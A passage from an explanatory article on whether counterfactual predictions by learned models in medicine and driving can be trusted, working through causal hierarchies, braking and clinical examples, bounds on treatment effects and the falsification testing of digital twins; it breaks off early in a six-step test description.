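# Can counterfactual predictions from learned models be trusted in medicine and driving, and what evidence would show it?

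## What a counterfactual prediction is and how a learned model makes one

A counterfactual prediction is a claim about what would have happened in an observed case if someone had acted differently. Doctors have long judged whether a patient who died on one drug would have lived on another, and accident investigators have long judged whether a car that hit a pedestrian would have stopped in time from a lower speed. Learned models, which are programs that predict using patterns found in past records, now make such judgements too. Each patient receives one treatment and each drive happens once, so nobody ever records the outcome being predicted.

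Ordinary prediction does not have this difficulty, but it is easy to mistake for counterfactual prediction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than the rest. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules, but the team kept them out of the planned clinical trial because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind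 of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, they suspect for the same reason.

A doctor who used such a model to choose whom to send home would send home the asthmatics. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue that this happens because the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but this was false for asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that this corrects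 a symptom of the mismatch but not the mismatch itself. Caruana (2022) remarked in a talk that the same model suits a health insurer as it is, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

Better data would not have helped. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) points out that the asthmatics' low death rate was not a recording error, and that cleaner records tend to make this kind of mismatch more pronounced. Checking that the model still predicts well once a hospital has started to use it is not enough either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has to cut back on radiotherapy for end-stage cancer and keeps it for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those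 with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients denied it are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's measured ability to distinguish short survivors from long ones goes up.

### Three kinds of question

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions into a three-level hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First-level questions ask what is likely, given what we see. Second-level questions ask what happens if we act, such as whether braking hard now will avoid an accident. Third-level questions ask what would have happened in this case had we acted otherwise, such as whether the hard braking prevented the accident. An interventional prediction answers a second-level question by stating what tends to happen when someone imposes an action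 on cases of a given kind, without using the outcome of any particular case. A counterfactual prediction answers a third-level question and uses the factual outcome, which is the outcome recorded under the action actually taken.

The three questions can have three different answers even in a small example. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented clinic with two treatments, A and B. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the records omit age. The physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. Patients recover on A if they are younger than 0.4, and on B only if they are younger than some lower age, which we set at 0.2.

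| Question | Put to the clinic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is likely, given what we see? | How many of the patients who received each treatment recovered? | A: 0%, B: 25% |
| What happens if we act? | How many would recover if every patient received the same treatment? | A: 40%, B: 20% |
| What would have happened in this case? | A patient took B and did not recover. How likely is it that A would have worked? | 33% |

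A is the better treatment, but B looks better in the records because the physicians gave A only to patients too old to recover on any treatment. The 33% comes from reasoning backwards. Failure on B shows that the patient's age was between 0.2 and 0.8, and A would have cured patients in the third of that range below 0.4. Calculating this figure requires knowing the rule by which age and treatment produce recovery, which neither the clinic's records nor a trial that reported only recovery rates would supply. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the three kinds of reasoning as increasingly difficult because each needs data or assumptions beyond those of the one before.

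Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes one case would have under each available action. For a patient who may or may not receive a drug, Y(1) is the outcome with the drug, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes can be observed, because the patient either receives the drug or does not. Statisticians traditionally call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term. The problem affects training as much as testing. A model can learn to recognise tumours from scans that experts have labelled, but no patient's record contains Y(1) − Y(0), so a model cannot learn the effect directly from examples.

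### Abduction, action, prediction

The standard way to compute a counterfactual starts from a structural causal model, which consists of the variables of interest, an equation that determines each variable from its causes, and a set of hidden factors with a probability for each of their possible values. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual as the result of three steps carried out on such a model. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) stops 22.5 m after the driver brakes, and we want to know how far it would have gone from 10 m/s. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops.

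1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances. Here these are the grip of the tyres and the state of the road, which together set the deceleration. It was 15² / (2 × 22.5) = 5 m/s².
2. Action: change the speed to 10 m/s and leave everything else alone, including the deceleration just inferred.
3. Prediction: run the equation again. The car would have stopped in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m.

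Suppose that cars brake at 7.5 m/s² on average. A model that skips abduction and uses this average predicts that the car stops in 10² / (2 × 7.5) = 6.7 m. This interventional prediction is reasonable for a typical car on a typical road, but it is 3.3 m too short for this car on this road. If a child had been standing 8 m ahead, the model would wrongly predict that the car stopped before reaching the child.

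Most of the difficulty is in abduction. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) calls it an inverse problem, since it runs the model backwards from results to causes, and rates it the most computationally demanding of the three steps. Abduction also depends on having the right equations. Suppose the 22.5 m included the distance the car travelled in the half second before the driver touched the brake. The car covered 7.5 m in that time and braked over the other 15 m, so it decelerated at 7.5 m/s². From 10 m/s it would have travelled 5 m before braking and 6.7 m while braking, or 11.7 m in total. The equations with and without the reaction time both reproduce the recorded stop exactly, but they give different distances for the stop from 10 m/s.

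*Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (Davis, 2013) applied the three steps to eight real collisions between cars and pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h limit, to estimate whether each car would have stopped in time had it been travelling at the limit. Investigators had measured the skid marks, how far the pedestrian was thrown and how bad the injuries were, but could not measure the road's friction, the driver's reaction time or the distance at which the driver saw the danger. Davis gave each of these unknowns a plausible range (0.5 to 2.5 seconds for the reaction time) and computed which combinations fitted the evidence. The probability that the car would have stopped was 0.63 to 0.76 in three collisions, 0.03 in one, and 0.29 to 0.55 in the other four. The evidence therefore left half the cases open, even though the physics of braking is about as well established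 as causal knowledge gets. The eight probabilities add up to an estimated 3.8 collisions avoided, whereas two conventional reconstructions, which put a single value on each unknown, gave three and one.

### Unmeasured confounding and overlap

Medicine rarely has an equation like the one for braking, and models there mostly compare patients who received different treatments. Whether the comparison is fair depends on two conditions.

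The records must include every factor that influenced both the action chosen and the outcome. A missing factor of this kind is called an unmeasured confounder. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For the same woman without the medication, it estimates 8%. This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking the drug. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that confounding can distort the size of an estimated effect and even reverse its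 sign, as seems to have happened here.

The other condition is overlap, which means that in cases like the one in question, people must sometimes have taken each of the actions being compared. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict how patients fare on ECMO, an intensive-care treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Because these records include nobody who went without ECMO, collecting more of them would not show what happens to such patients.

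A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the stated kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. A randomized trial meets both conditions for the treatments it compares, because it assigns them by chance. With ordinary records, the modeller has to assume there is no confounding, and there are theoretical limits on how far anyone can check that assumption.

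### The models that give such answers

Treatment-effect estimators are the most direct method. They take a description of a patient and return the expected difference in outcome between treating and not treating people who fit it. The simplest version fits one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated, enters the same description into both, and subtracts the untreated prediction from the treated one. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) introduced causal forests, which combine many decision trees and assume that the data include every confounder. A treatment-effect estimate is an interventional prediction in the terms used above, because it does not take into account how the particular patient eventually fared.

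A world model predicts the next state of a patient or a scene from the current state and an action, and its user can run it forward step by step. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models for driving. One of these, Vista, generates video of the road ahead for a given steering angle and speed or for a chosen path. Medical versions are fewer. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition. Some of the systems it discusses simulate how a disease would develop under alternative treatments, but most of the work is retrospective, tied to a single task or still preclinical.

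A counterfactual prediction requires more than running a world model forward with a different action. Fan and colleagues treat forecasting, simulation under a chosen action and counterfactual comparison as separate capabilities. According to Zidan and colleagues, to make a counterfactual prediction the model must first infer from the recorded drive the state of the scene and the chance events that shaped it, then hold these fixed while it changes the driver's action. Several hidden states can usually explain the same recording. If the software instead samples new behaviour for the other drivers on every run, the result describes similar scenes rather than the recorded one, and a driver who hesitated at the junction in the recording may not hesitate in the simulation.

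A digital twin is a simulation of one particular patient, vehicle or process, used to predict how it would respond to interventions. Many digital twins use equations for the underlying mechanism, and new measurements update the simulation to match its physical counterpart. In principle this suits abduction well, since each measurement narrows down the hidden circumstances of that one case, but it helps only to the extent that the equations are correct.

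Language models don't need an explicit causal model, because the user can ask the counterfactual question in words. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an older model, the details of a loan and asked it to suppose that the interest rate had been 13.08% instead of 14.99%. GPT-3.5 replied with reasoning that looked coherent, but this is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because no record exists of the loan at the other rate. The paper also cautions that the best model for prediction may not be the best for constructing counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) applies language-model agents to cases of patient survival and ties its altered cases to the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. These steps clarify what the agents' answer is supposed to mean, but the answer may still be wrong.

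The word counterfactual has another use in machine learning, which causes a lot of confusion. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a model's input that would flip its output. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses counterfactuals in a similar way, for instance to test whether a program labelled a picture "cow" because of the animal's body or because of the grass behind it. With PREDICT, if a clinic called any risk above 10% high, deleting the woman's medication from the form would move her from high risk to low. That is a correct description of the model, and a doctor could verify it in seconds by changing the entry, but it does not predict what would happen to the woman if she stopped taking the drug.

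### Average, subgroup and individual claims

"This drug lowers the risk of death" may be a claim about a whole population, about patients of a certain kind or about one person. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, and a randomized trial estimates it by comparing the two arms. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean among people who share certain recorded characteristics, such as women over 70 with diabetes. Estimating it requires enough such people under each treatment, but a trial large enough to establish the overall average may include only a few. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) calls this conditional average the finest summary of mean effects that recorded characteristics can support.

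The effect on an individual is a different quantity from the average effect on people with the same recorded characteristics, however many are recorded. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that two people with identical records can respond differently because of something the records omit, and that one person's response may vary from one occasion to another. So the "individualized" predictions that developers advertise are usually averages over people with similar records.

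Randomization does not close this gap because, as *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) explains, nobody knows how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person. If 60% of patients in a trial recover with a drug and 40% recover without it, the drug may help 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it may help 60% and harm the other 40%. The trial's results would be the same in either case. In the braking example, the equation related the two outcomes by using the same deceleration for the stops from 15 m/s and 10 m/s. Without such an equation, a claim about one patient is safest when one of the two outcomes is nearly certain. If almost nobody with a condition survives untreated, a doctor can say with some confidence that a treated patient who lived would otherwise have died.

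## What theory says can and cannot be checked

A large randomized trial can determine how a population would fare if everyone in it received the same treatment, which ordinary records alone cannot. Even such a trial leaves open how one patient would have fared on the other treatment. Both limits are mathematical results, so more data of the same kind cannot remove them. Extra assumptions can, and some unusual experiments determine more than researchers long thought possible.

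### Why records cannot certify a model

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for a digital twin to be correct. The twin takes a starting state, such as a patient's age and vital signs on admission, and a sequence of actions, such as the treatments for the next day, and simulates the course of events that follows. Most twins use random numbers, so repeated runs from the same inputs give a range of courses. The twin is interventionally correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, its simulated courses have the same distribution as the real courses that would follow if someone imposed those actions on cases with that starting state.

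This standard applies to interventional predictions. If 30% of a certain kind of patient would die under a treatment, a twin that predicts 30% can be correct without being able to identify which patients would die. That is enough to choose a treatment policy, but a counterfactual prediction about one patient requires more.

Records of past decisions cannot establish even interventional correctness. Cornish and colleagues prove this for digital twins by adapting a standard result in causal inference. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 similar patients, of whom 600 received a drug and 480 of those survived. The records do not show how many of the other 400 would have survived with the drug, so they cannot confirm any single prediction between 48% and 88% for the survival rate if all 1,000 had received it.

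1. A twin predicts that 80% would survive if all 1,000 patients received the drug. This matches the 480 survivors out of 600.
2. Nobody knows how the other 400 would have fared on the drug, because they did not take it.
3. Imagine that 320 of the 400 would have survived on it. Then imagine that only 100 would have. The hospital's records are the same in both cases, since they contain only the outcomes of treatments that patients received.
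4. If everyone took the drug, 800 patients would survive in the one case and 580 in the other. The twin's 80% is right in the one and wrong in the other.
5. A check that uses only the records must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot certify the twin.

Data on a million patients would give the hospital a very precise survival rate for the treated, but no information about how the untreated would have fared on the drug. The theorem applies whenever some cases did not receive the action, which is true of nearly every dataset.

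A twin that fits the records better may even be the worse one. Cornish and colleagues imagine a fleet of cars whose records omit the age of the brake pads. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and avoid braking hard, so the hard stops in the records come from cars with new pads. A twin that models only new pads therefore matches the records closely, while one that models the whole fleet looks less accurate because it predicts skids that rarely appear in them.

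Certification is possible in principle if there is no unmeasured confounding. A randomized trial guarantees this by design. The condition also holds when the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, which may be a reasonable assumption in some low-level physics and engineering. For processes with a random element, Cornish and colleagues think ordinary datasets rarely meet the condition. Even if the fleet's owner started recording the age of the pads, the weather might confound the comparison in the same way.

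The problem also affects twins that take over partway through a case. A twin may predict well when it has controlled the treatment from the start, but badly when a doctor with information the twin lacks chose the earlier treatment. The doctor's choice is a clue to the patient's condition, and the twin's calculation leaves that clue out. Counterfactual predictions can have this problem because they start from recorded cases, in which people usually made the earlier decisions.

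Records can still rule out some predictions. If everyone took the drug, survival would be between 48%, if none of the 400 untreated patients would have survived on it, and 88%, if all of them would have. A twin that predicts 95% is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. The economist Charles Manski published the basic calculation for this range in 1990, and Cornish and colleagues build a statistical test that looks for predictions outside such ranges. The width of the range equals the share of patients who did not receive the action, here 40%, and nobody can narrow it without further assumptions. The range is much wider for sequences of decisions. If doctors make five yes-or-no decisions and each splits the patients evenly, only one patient in 32 follows any particular sequence, and the range is about 97 percentage points wide.

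### What a randomized trial leaves open

A randomized trial removes this uncertainty about the population. Suppose a trial is so large that chance doesn't affect its results, and that 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without it. Each patient belongs to one of four groups, although nobody can tell which. Some would live only with the treatment ("saved"), some would live only without it ("killed"), some would live either way, and some would die either way.

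The trial supplies two equations:

- saved + live either way = 60%
- killed + live either way = 50%

Subtracting one from the other shows that the share of patients the treatment saves is 10 percentage points higher than the share it kills. The share killed cannot be negative, so the treatment saves at least 10% of patients. It saves at most 50%, because only 50% die without it. The share killed therefore lies between 0% and 40%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) gives the general formulas, which Tian and Pearl derived in 2000.

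Two simple models show that both ends of the range are possible. In both, patients have hidden scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a treated patient lives if the score is below 60. An untreated patient lives if the score is below 50 in the mild model, or if it is 50 or above in the drastic model. In the drastic model, patients who score 60 or above therefore die if treated and live if untreated.

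| | Mild model | Drastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Killed by the treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Live either way | 50% | 10% |
| Die either way | 40% | 0% |
| Survival if everyone is treated | 60% | 60% |
| Survival if nobody is treated | 50% | 50% |

The models fit the trial equally well but give different answers for almost every patient. According to the mild model, a treated patient who died would have died anyway. According to the drastic model, the same patient would certainly have lived without the treatment. For a treated patient who survived, the probability that they would have died without the treatment is 17% in the mild model (10 out of 60) and 83% in the drastic one (50 out of 60).

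If 60% survive with a treatment and only 2% without it, the same formulas put the share saved between 58% and 60%. Recording more about patients can help narrow this range because it may identify groups in which almost everyone lives or almost everyone dies under one of the options.

Researchers usually get a single answer by assuming that the treatment harms no one, an assumption called monotonicity. The share killed is then zero, the share saved is exactly 10%, and only the mild model remains possible. The trial's results do not support this assumption, since they would be the same if it were false. A trial can refute it, by showing that the treatment lowers survival overall or in some subgroup, but cannot confirm it. The assumption is plainly false for an operation that kills some patients. A weaker assumption gives a weaker conclusion. If the treatment kills at most 5% of patients, for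 example, it saves between 10% and 15%. Maringgele and Etesami's calculations treat assumptions and experiments alike, as constraints that narrow the range but bring either the expense of running a trial or the burden of committing to an assumption.

### The dependence between two outcomes in one person

The same gap appears when outcomes are measured on a scale, such as blood pressure. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) separates the distribution of outcomes that a digital twin predicts under each action from the dependence it predicts between the same person's outcomes with and without treatment. This dependence, which statisticians describe with a function called a copula, is whether those who do well with the treatment would also do well without it.

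A trial can test the twin's outcome distributions by comparing its simulated treated patients with the real treated patients, and its simulated untreated patients with the real untreated ones. Average effects, including averages within subgroups, depend only on these distributions. The share of people who benefit, the spread of individual effects and the probability that the treatment caused a particular outcome also depend on the copula. No data can test the copula, because nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without treatment.

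Laudy illustrates this with two simulators of the same 1,000 people, where higher outcomes are better. In both, outcomes average 6 with treatment and 5 without it, with a standard deviation of 2 either way. In the first simulator, a person's two outcomes are strongly correlated (0.9), and 13% of people are worse off with treatment. In the second, the correlation is −0.5, and 39% are worse off. Both give the same average effect and pass every test against observed outcomes. A doctor who trusted the first would recommend the treatment widely, while one who trusted the second would want to choose patients carefully.

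In this example, the share of people who benefit could be as low as about 20%. Laudy gives a minimum of 60%, but that figure requires the two outcomes to follow a joint normal distribution. The trial results would be the same if the treatment made 80% of people very slightly worse off and raised the outcome of the other 20% by about 5 points.

Developers can choose a copula without noticing. If a program simulates a patient with and without the treatment, and draws fresh random numbers for each run, the patient's two outcomes are independent except for what the recorded characteristics explain. In Laudy's example, a correlation of zero would put the share harmed at 36%. Reusing the same random numbers for both runs produces a different dependence, determined by how the code is written. Asking a language model for each outcome in a separate query has the same effect as drawing fresh random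 numbers. Developers can instead ask for both outcomes in one prompt, but Laudy stresses that this imposes a dependence without providing evidence that it is real.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) similarly describes the interventional part of a causal model as typically testable and the counterfactual part as an arbitrary choice that no experiment can falsify. Its method lets an analyst change the counterfactual assumption without changing any interventional prediction. The analyst could then report how much an answer about individuals depends on that assumption.

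Laudy also states that data can validate the outcome distributions to any desired precision, which is true of trial data. With ordinary records, the theorem of Cornish and colleagues applies to these distributions too, because the records show how patients fared on a drug only if a doctor chose to give it to them.

### From the action taken to the action not taken

A model's accuracy for the action taken is informative about its accuracy for the other action only to the extent that a term Laudy calls the extrapolation penalty, δ, is small. If the model's error for the action taken is at most ε, its error for the other action, in people with the same recorded characteristics, is at most ε + δ. Developers often argue that a model that predicts recorded outcomes accurately should also be trusted about the action not taken, and the penalty makes that step explicit.

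For example, suppose a model predicts that treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points, and its predicted survival rate for treated patients is within 2 points of the truth. If δ is zero, the prediction for untreated patients is also within 2 points, so the two errors add up to at most 4 and the treatment certainly helps. If δ is 10 points, the errors could add up to 14, and the treatment might do harm.

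Laudy expects the penalty to be small when the model uses the same internal mechanism for both actions, the validation data include some cases of each, and the actions are similar, such as two doses of one drug rather than a drug and an operation. The penalty may be large when the treatment is unlike anything in the training data or works through a mechanism that the model has learned badly. The hardest case is when nobody has validated the model's predictions for one of the actions. An example is a doctor asking what would happen without ECMO when the model learned only from patients who received it.

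There are three ways to look for a large penalty:

- Measure the model's error separately for each action, where the data contain both. If it is off by 2 points for treated patients and 9 for untreated ones, the penalty is at least 7.
- Compare the model's average treatment effect with the effect found in a trial. A large discrepancy alongside small errors for each action suggests that accuracy is not carrying over.
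- Run the model on two conditions that are known to have the same results, such as two identical placebos. Any difference in its accuracy is a fault.

None of these measures the penalty for an action that is missing from the data. Laudy acknowledges that the assumption can fail without being detected, and that a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the alternatives. The inequality also holds for any model if δ is large enough, and the theory does not supply a value for δ. The use of the inequality is therefore to make developers state and defend one.

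### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

Some counterfactual questions can be answered from data. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2007) consider which ones could be answered with the results of every possible experiment. One such question is how untreated patients would have fared with treatment. When treatment and no treatment are the only options, the answer can be found by subtraction.

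In the earlier trial example, 60% of patients survive with the treatment and 50% without it. Suppose that outside the trial, doctors choose half of the same population to treat, and 80% of each half survive. Treated survivors then make up 40% of all patients. The trial showed that 60% of all patients would survive if everyone were treated, so the other 20% must come from the untreated half. That is 40% of the untreated half, so treating them would have halved their survival rate from 80%. Untreated survivors also make up 40% of all patients, and 50% would survive if no one were treated, so the other 10% must come from the treated half. Only 20% of the treated would therefore have survived without the treatment.

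In this example the doctors chose very well, so their choices add information the trial lacked. Without treatment, survival in the treated half would have fallen from 80% to 20%, so the treatment saved at least 60% of that half, or 30% of all patients. By the same reasoning, it would have killed at least 20% of all patients if everyone had received it. The range for patients saved shrinks from 10–50% to 30–50%, and the range for patients killed shrinks from 0–40% to 20–40%. The trial alone was compatible with the treatment harming no one, but the combined data rule that out. Combining data does not always help this much. In an example by Maringgele and Etesami, records alone leave a range 60 points wide for the share who benefit, and adding experiments on both options guarantees only that the range narrows to 40 points.

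The subtraction fails with three treatments because it gives only a combined total for the two groups of patients who took something else. It also cannot answer questions that use the outcome of the individual case, such as whether an untreated patient who died would have lived with the treatment. Shpitser and Pearl prove that even the results of every possible experiment cannot answer that question without further assumptions. They also give a general procedure that starts from a diagram of which variables influence which, and either expresses a counterfactual in terms of experimental results or shows that this is impossible. Roughly, it is impossible when the counterfactual requires one variable to have two different values at once within a part of the system that shares hidden causes.

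Assumptions about the form of the equations can make far more counterfactual questions answerable. In a linear model, every counterfactual can be identified from experiments. If a treatment adds a fixed amount to everyone's outcome, an experiment reveals the amount, and adding it to an untreated patient's recorded outcome gives that patient's outcome with treatment. Shpitser and Pearl present their analysis as a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, who had argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. They argue that it separates testable counterfactuals from the rest and shows which assumptions would make the rest testable. This answers Dawid for the counterfactuals they show to be testable, but his objection still applies to claims about individuals wherever linearity or a similar assumption is hard to defend.

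### Sampling a counterfactual directly

Shpitser and Pearl assumed that experimenters can only observe a system or intervene on it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Counterfactual Realizability* that a suitable experiment can sometimes sample a counterfactual distribution directly, and they call such a distribution realizable. The basic physical constraint is that each case can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, a patient given a drug may have changed by the time of a second attempt.

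The main example is software that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that the software penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because pedestrians and other drivers may react differently to a red car. To isolate colour's effect on the software, the auditors need to know whether a blue car, driven exactly as it was, would have received a ticket if the footage had shown a red one. An experiment that gives drivers cars of random colours does not answer this, because colour could affect both the driving and the software's decision.

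The auditors can edit the footage to change the car's colour. The driving was recorded with a blue car, and the software then judges a red one. The driving and the judgement each happen once, with different colours, so every edited clip gives a real sample of the counterfactual outcome. This works because colour reaches the software only through the pixels, which the auditors can change without altering anything else.

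In a related design, a doctor would write down which treatment she would choose, and experimenters would then assign one at random. By grouping patients by the doctor's choice, the experimenters could learn how each group fares on each treatment. They could then answer the question about untreated patients for any number of treatments, even when the subtraction fails. This depends on the doctor writing down the choice she would really have made.

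Neither design reveals what share of patients a treatment saves, because that would require observing the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that if even the most capable experimenter could not sample a counterfactual directly, no combination of data that can be collected determines its exact value, unless the analyst assumes something about the form of the equations. Such data can still narrow the range of possible values.

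### Agreement in every experiment performed

Many systems that people want to simulate contain feedback. Blood pressure and heart rate affect each other, and drivers at a junction respond to one another. The result of an action is then the balance the system settles into, called an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) gives an example with two agents, each of which reduces its activity by half of the other's activity. Raising one agent's baseline by 1 lowers the other's activity by 0.67, whereas a model that ignores the feedback predicts no effect.

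They prove that two such systems can agree in every experiment performed and still differ on a counterfactual. The same thing can happen in a much simpler system without feedback. Suppose one machine's output equals its setting plus a hidden factor, which is +1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half. A second machine works the same way, except that the hidden factor's sign reverses at high settings. At any setting, both machines produce an output one unit above the setting half the time and one unit below it the other half, so experiments on the setting cannot distinguish them. But if a case recorded at a setting of 10 had an output of 11, the first machine would have produced 21 at a setting of 20, while the second would have produced 19 because the sign reverses there.

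The theorem covers any finite set of experiments, provided the system has a component that neither the experiments nor the hypothetical action manipulates directly. This component must affect the outcome in question and have an input that the hypothetical action would change and that the component does not influence. If no component meets these conditions, the construction does not work and the experiments may settle the question.

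Dadgostari and Nazemi also show that the flipping machine is ruled out if a higher value of the hidden factor means a higher output at every setting. A recorded output then shows how that case ranks among all cases at that setting, and the counterfactual prediction is the output with the same rank at the other setting. Suppose two systems share this property and the same causal diagram, settle into equilibrium by the same rule, and respond identically when experimenters fix the inputs of each relevant component. Their counterfactuals for fully recorded cases must then be the same. Matching averages and variances is generally not enough. A normal and an exponential distribution can have the same mean and variance, but 2.3% of cases in the normal distribution are more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5.0% in the exponential.

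This assumption is about the hidden factor, so it differs from assuming that a treatment harms no one, although both rule out the drastic model of the 60% and 50% trial. It is plausible for braking, because poor grip lengthens the stop at every speed, but often doubtful in medicine. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so a patient who would die sooner than most others without it may outlive most of them if all are treated.

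## Ways to show that a model is wrong

Records of past decisions can show that some of a model's predictions about an action are wrong, though they cannot prove that the predictions are right. Other tests don't require data on the action's outcome. In these, someone changes the model's input, such as the treatment or the patient's history, and checks whether the prediction changes sensibly.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

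Suppose 70% of patients with some illness received a drug, and 80% of those patients survived. The treated survivors make up 56% of all patients. If the untreated 30% had also received the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might have survived. Manski's range for survival if everyone received the drug is therefore 56% to 86%, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing whom to treat.

A model that predicts 90% is therefore wrong, while one that predicts 60% may be right. If it is, only 13% of the untreated patients would have survived on the drug. A doctor might find that absurd if the untreated patients were the mildest cases, but the survival figures alone do not rule it out.

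Unlike a percentage, blood pressure and blood sodium have no natural minimum and maximum, so the analyst has to choose limits. Cornish and colleagues replace any reading outside the limits with the nearest limit, for both real and simulated patients. For example, with sodium limits of 135 and 145 units and an average of 140 among the 70% of patients who received a treatment, the average if everyone had received it would lie between 138.5 and 141.5. This rule hides extreme errors, because simulated readings of 150 and 190 would both count as 145.

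### Following a sequence of treatments

Hospital patients usually receive a series of treatments, and Manski's range becomes very wide when few patients received exactly the series being studied. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by focusing on patients whose condition develops in a particular way, because doctors often treat such patients alike. But it is hard to tell who belongs to this group, because if a patient received something else in the first hour, the records do not show how her condition would have developed under the series being studied.

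An invented example shows how their method deals with this. A hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment series is intravenous fluids in the first hour and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in the second. The question is how many of the patients whose blood pressure would still be low after the fluids would survive if given the whole series.

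1. In the first hour, 900 patients receive fluids and 100 do not.
2. Blood pressure is still low in 300 of the 900. The other 600 are outside the group, so the analyst removes them.
3. In the second hour, doctors give a vasopressor to 270 of the 300, and 162 of the 270 survive.
4. The remaining 30 departed from the series in the second hour, and the 100 patients without fluids departed from it in the first. Nobody knows how these 130 would have fared on it. The analyst counts them all as deaths for the lower limit and all as survivors for the upper limit.
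5. The limits are 162 out of 400, or 40.5%, and 292 out of 400, or 73%.

Some of the 100 patients without fluids would have had low blood pressure after receiving them, and only those patients belong to the group. Cornish and colleagues prove that including all 100 can widen the range but cannot make it exclude the true figure. For example, if 40 of them belonged, the correct range would be 47.6% to 68.2%, which lies within the range calculated from all 100.

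For comparison, suppose that 30 of the 600 patients removed in step 2 also received a vasopressor, and 24 of them survived. Then 300 of the original 1,000 patients followed the series and 186 of those survived, so Manski's original range for the whole population is 18.6% to 88.6%. A digital twin that predicts 80% survival for both the population and the low-pressure group passes the test on the population but fails the test on the group. The width of each range equals the share of patients who departed from the series, which is 70% for the population and 32.5% for the group.

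They also prove that nobody can narrow these ranges without further assumptions, and they show that the analyst must define the group by a range of readings, such as blood pressure below a certain level. For a group defined by one exact value of a continuous measurement, the data generally give no limits beyond those the analyst assumed at the start.

### Testing the Pulse Physiology Engine

Cornish and colleagues used these ranges to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used in medical education, research and training. They compared it with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at one American hospital between 2001 and 2012. The records gave each patient's condition and doses of fluids and vasopressors every hour for the first four hours. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, which made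 25 possible treatments per hour.

The test had six steps:

1. They set aside 583 patients and used them to choose what to test. Each choice consisted of a physiological quantity, an hour, a series of treatments and a group of patients. Groups depended on sex, age and whether the quantity was above or below its median. Using separate patients for this step kept chance patterns in the main data from influencing the choice.
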